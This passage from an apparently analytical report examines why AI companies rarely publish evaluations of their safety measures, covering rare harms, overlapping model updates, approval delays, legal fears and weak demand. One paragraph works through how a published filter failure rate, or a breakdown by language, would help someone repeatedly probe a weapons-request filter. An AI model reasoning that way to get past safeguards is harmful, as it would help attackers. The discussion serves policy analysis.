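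The company would also have to find out which users had died. Such harm can build up over months. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They point out that developers test many controls on short interactions. An analyst who counted harmful conversations one by one could miss a pattern spread across many chats.

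For large attacks, there may be no events to count. If a certain kind of AI-assisted attack would happen on average once every 20 years without a safeguard, about 95% of years would pass without one. A year without an attack after a company introduces the safeguard is therefore almost no evidence that it works.

The rarity of deaths and attacks is a good explanation for the lack of estimates of them, but it cannot explain why large companies publish so few estimates of how a measure changed their models' replies.

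### Documented reasons and plausible guesses

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, lists obstacles to monitoring. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The workshops show which obstacles practitioners see, but not how often each one stopped a study.

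Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that few people who test AI agents examine the logs because doing it well takes time and money, and there is "too little accountability for skipping it." This is their judgment rather than a survey result, and it concerns logs from tests, not from customer use.

The comparison is still useful because test logs contain no customers' secrets. If people neglect those logs too, privacy can't be the whole explanation. In a test of AI agents for airline customer service, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

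The evidence for the various explanations differs a lot:

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Several changes at once | Documented in live products |
| Cost and slow approval | Documented in workshop remarks and papers |
| Secrecy about safeguards | Documented as a reason that companies and researchers give |
| Legal exposure | Documented for sharing data, inferred for a finding that a safeguard failed |
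| Little outside demand | Inferred by researchers, partly from disclosure scores |
| No team responsible | Inferred |
| Pressure to act at once | Inferred from the timing of measures |
| Little reward for null results | Inferred, with some evidence against it |

### Too many changes and too little time

When an AI product changes in two ways at once, the effect of one change can be mistaken for the effect of the other. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in a live AI design tool that switched to a newer model midway through the study. Server errors fell from 1.3% to 0.3% in the control group, which did not have the feature under test. A before-and-after comparison could have credited that fall to the feature, but having a control group over the same days prevented this mistake. Many AI companies already run such experiments, so overlapping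 changes are a better explanation for why some estimates are wrong than for why so few are made.

Silent updates make the problem worse for outsiders. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports chatbots' answers to the same questions, asked repeatedly. Mistral renamed its chatbot's incognito mode on 27 September, and an option called Think disappeared the next day. The chatbot's average confidence in its judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became almost three times as long. Mistral had been moving accounts to the new version in phases since 14 September, so users switched on different dates. If it had kept those dates, Mistral could have compared accounts that had switched with accounts that had not, which an outsider with one account could not do.

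Internal approval can also take longer than a model stays in use. A participant in one of the NIST workshops said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with people. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in August, October and November 2025. A team that waited three months for permission to study the August model would have been two models behind.

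Scandals leave even less time for evaluation. X restricted Grok about two weeks after the surge in abusive images began, and it would have found it very hard to defend leaving the feature on for a random half of users. Such pressure plausibly prevents some evaluations, but no public document appears to show X or another company rejecting a study for this reason. The pressure to act quickly can also be justified. JCOTS argues that legislators should not wait for complete evidence before acting against severe harm, and that a lack of public data delayed action on social media. A company that routinely keeps daily counts can act at once and still evaluate the measure later.

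Such analyses may be rare because nobody is responsible for them, but the evidence for this is thin. Rao and colleagues list the question of who should monitor AI systems as unsettled, which doesn't show that any particular company lacks a team for it. Evaluating a filter may require engineers who know when it changed, staff with access to conversations, and lawyers who approve the use of the data, and each group could easily assume that the job belonged to another. But OpenAI brought together the data and skills needed to test its forecasts of model behaviour, so a large company can do this when it considers the question important.

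### Lawsuits and secrets

Companies may fear that such analyses would be used against them in court. According to JCOTS, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. Lawyers for a bereaved family would want an internal study showing that a safeguard had failed, especially if the company had known for months. The fear is realistic, since the news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright have used against the company details of its programme for testing and filtering copied text.

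Still, the claim that this fear prevents evaluations is an inference. Rao and colleagues quote an earlier edition of the transparency index, which lists "legal exposure from data transparency" as a reason for withholding information. That reason concerns sharing data, not studying whether a safeguard works. Skipping such studies may also be legally risky, because a company that never measured a safeguard will find it harder to show in court that the safeguard was adequate.

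Companies have a better argument for keeping some failure rates secret. Suppose a company reports that its filter lets through 1% of requests for help with a weapon. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts then knows they have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A breakdown by language would help them even more, because they could switch to the language in which the filter works worst. People can discover such weaknesses by trying, but each attempt risks getting them banned.

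This argument is much weaker for measures that protect users from a chatbot's bad replies. Few people are trying to make ChatGPT respond badly to their own distress, so publishing the failure rate for those replies would help hardly anyone do harm. Even for measures against misuse, a company can often publish the overall effect without the details an attacker needs.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro made that kind of compromise in their study of deepfake pornography. They withheld the names of two of the three sites they studied, because naming them could bring in new visitors. They released the data without those names, which other researchers can request. Readers can still see the main result, that activity on those sites did not fall after a large deepfake forum closed.

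### Who asks for the result?

A company gains from announcing that a safety measure cut harmful replies by 65%, and much less from announcing that another did nothing. This would explain why few null results are published, but some do appear. The Nextdoor trials found no effect on behaviour, and experiments with about 100,000 users each almost certainly needed the platform's cooperation. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot did not measurably change the behaviour of Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. Nobody can count the null or unfavourable results that companies kept to themselves.

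Weak outside demand fits the evidence better. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues infer that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more, and IBM scored 95. One participant in the NIST workshops said customers have no reason to pay for monitoring unless they want it. A business customer such as a bank can ask for evidence before it signs a contract, but someone using a free chatbot has no such leverage. That could explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more, although neither source tests it.

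Public reports of harm don't create much demand for these analyses either. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response or correction. If nobody checks whether a company fixed a problem, the company has little reason to measure how well the fix worked.

Some evaluations may exist that the public hasn't seen. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assessed 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to share information privately. A regulator could therefore have an estimate of a filter's effect while the chatbot's users have only the company's announcement.
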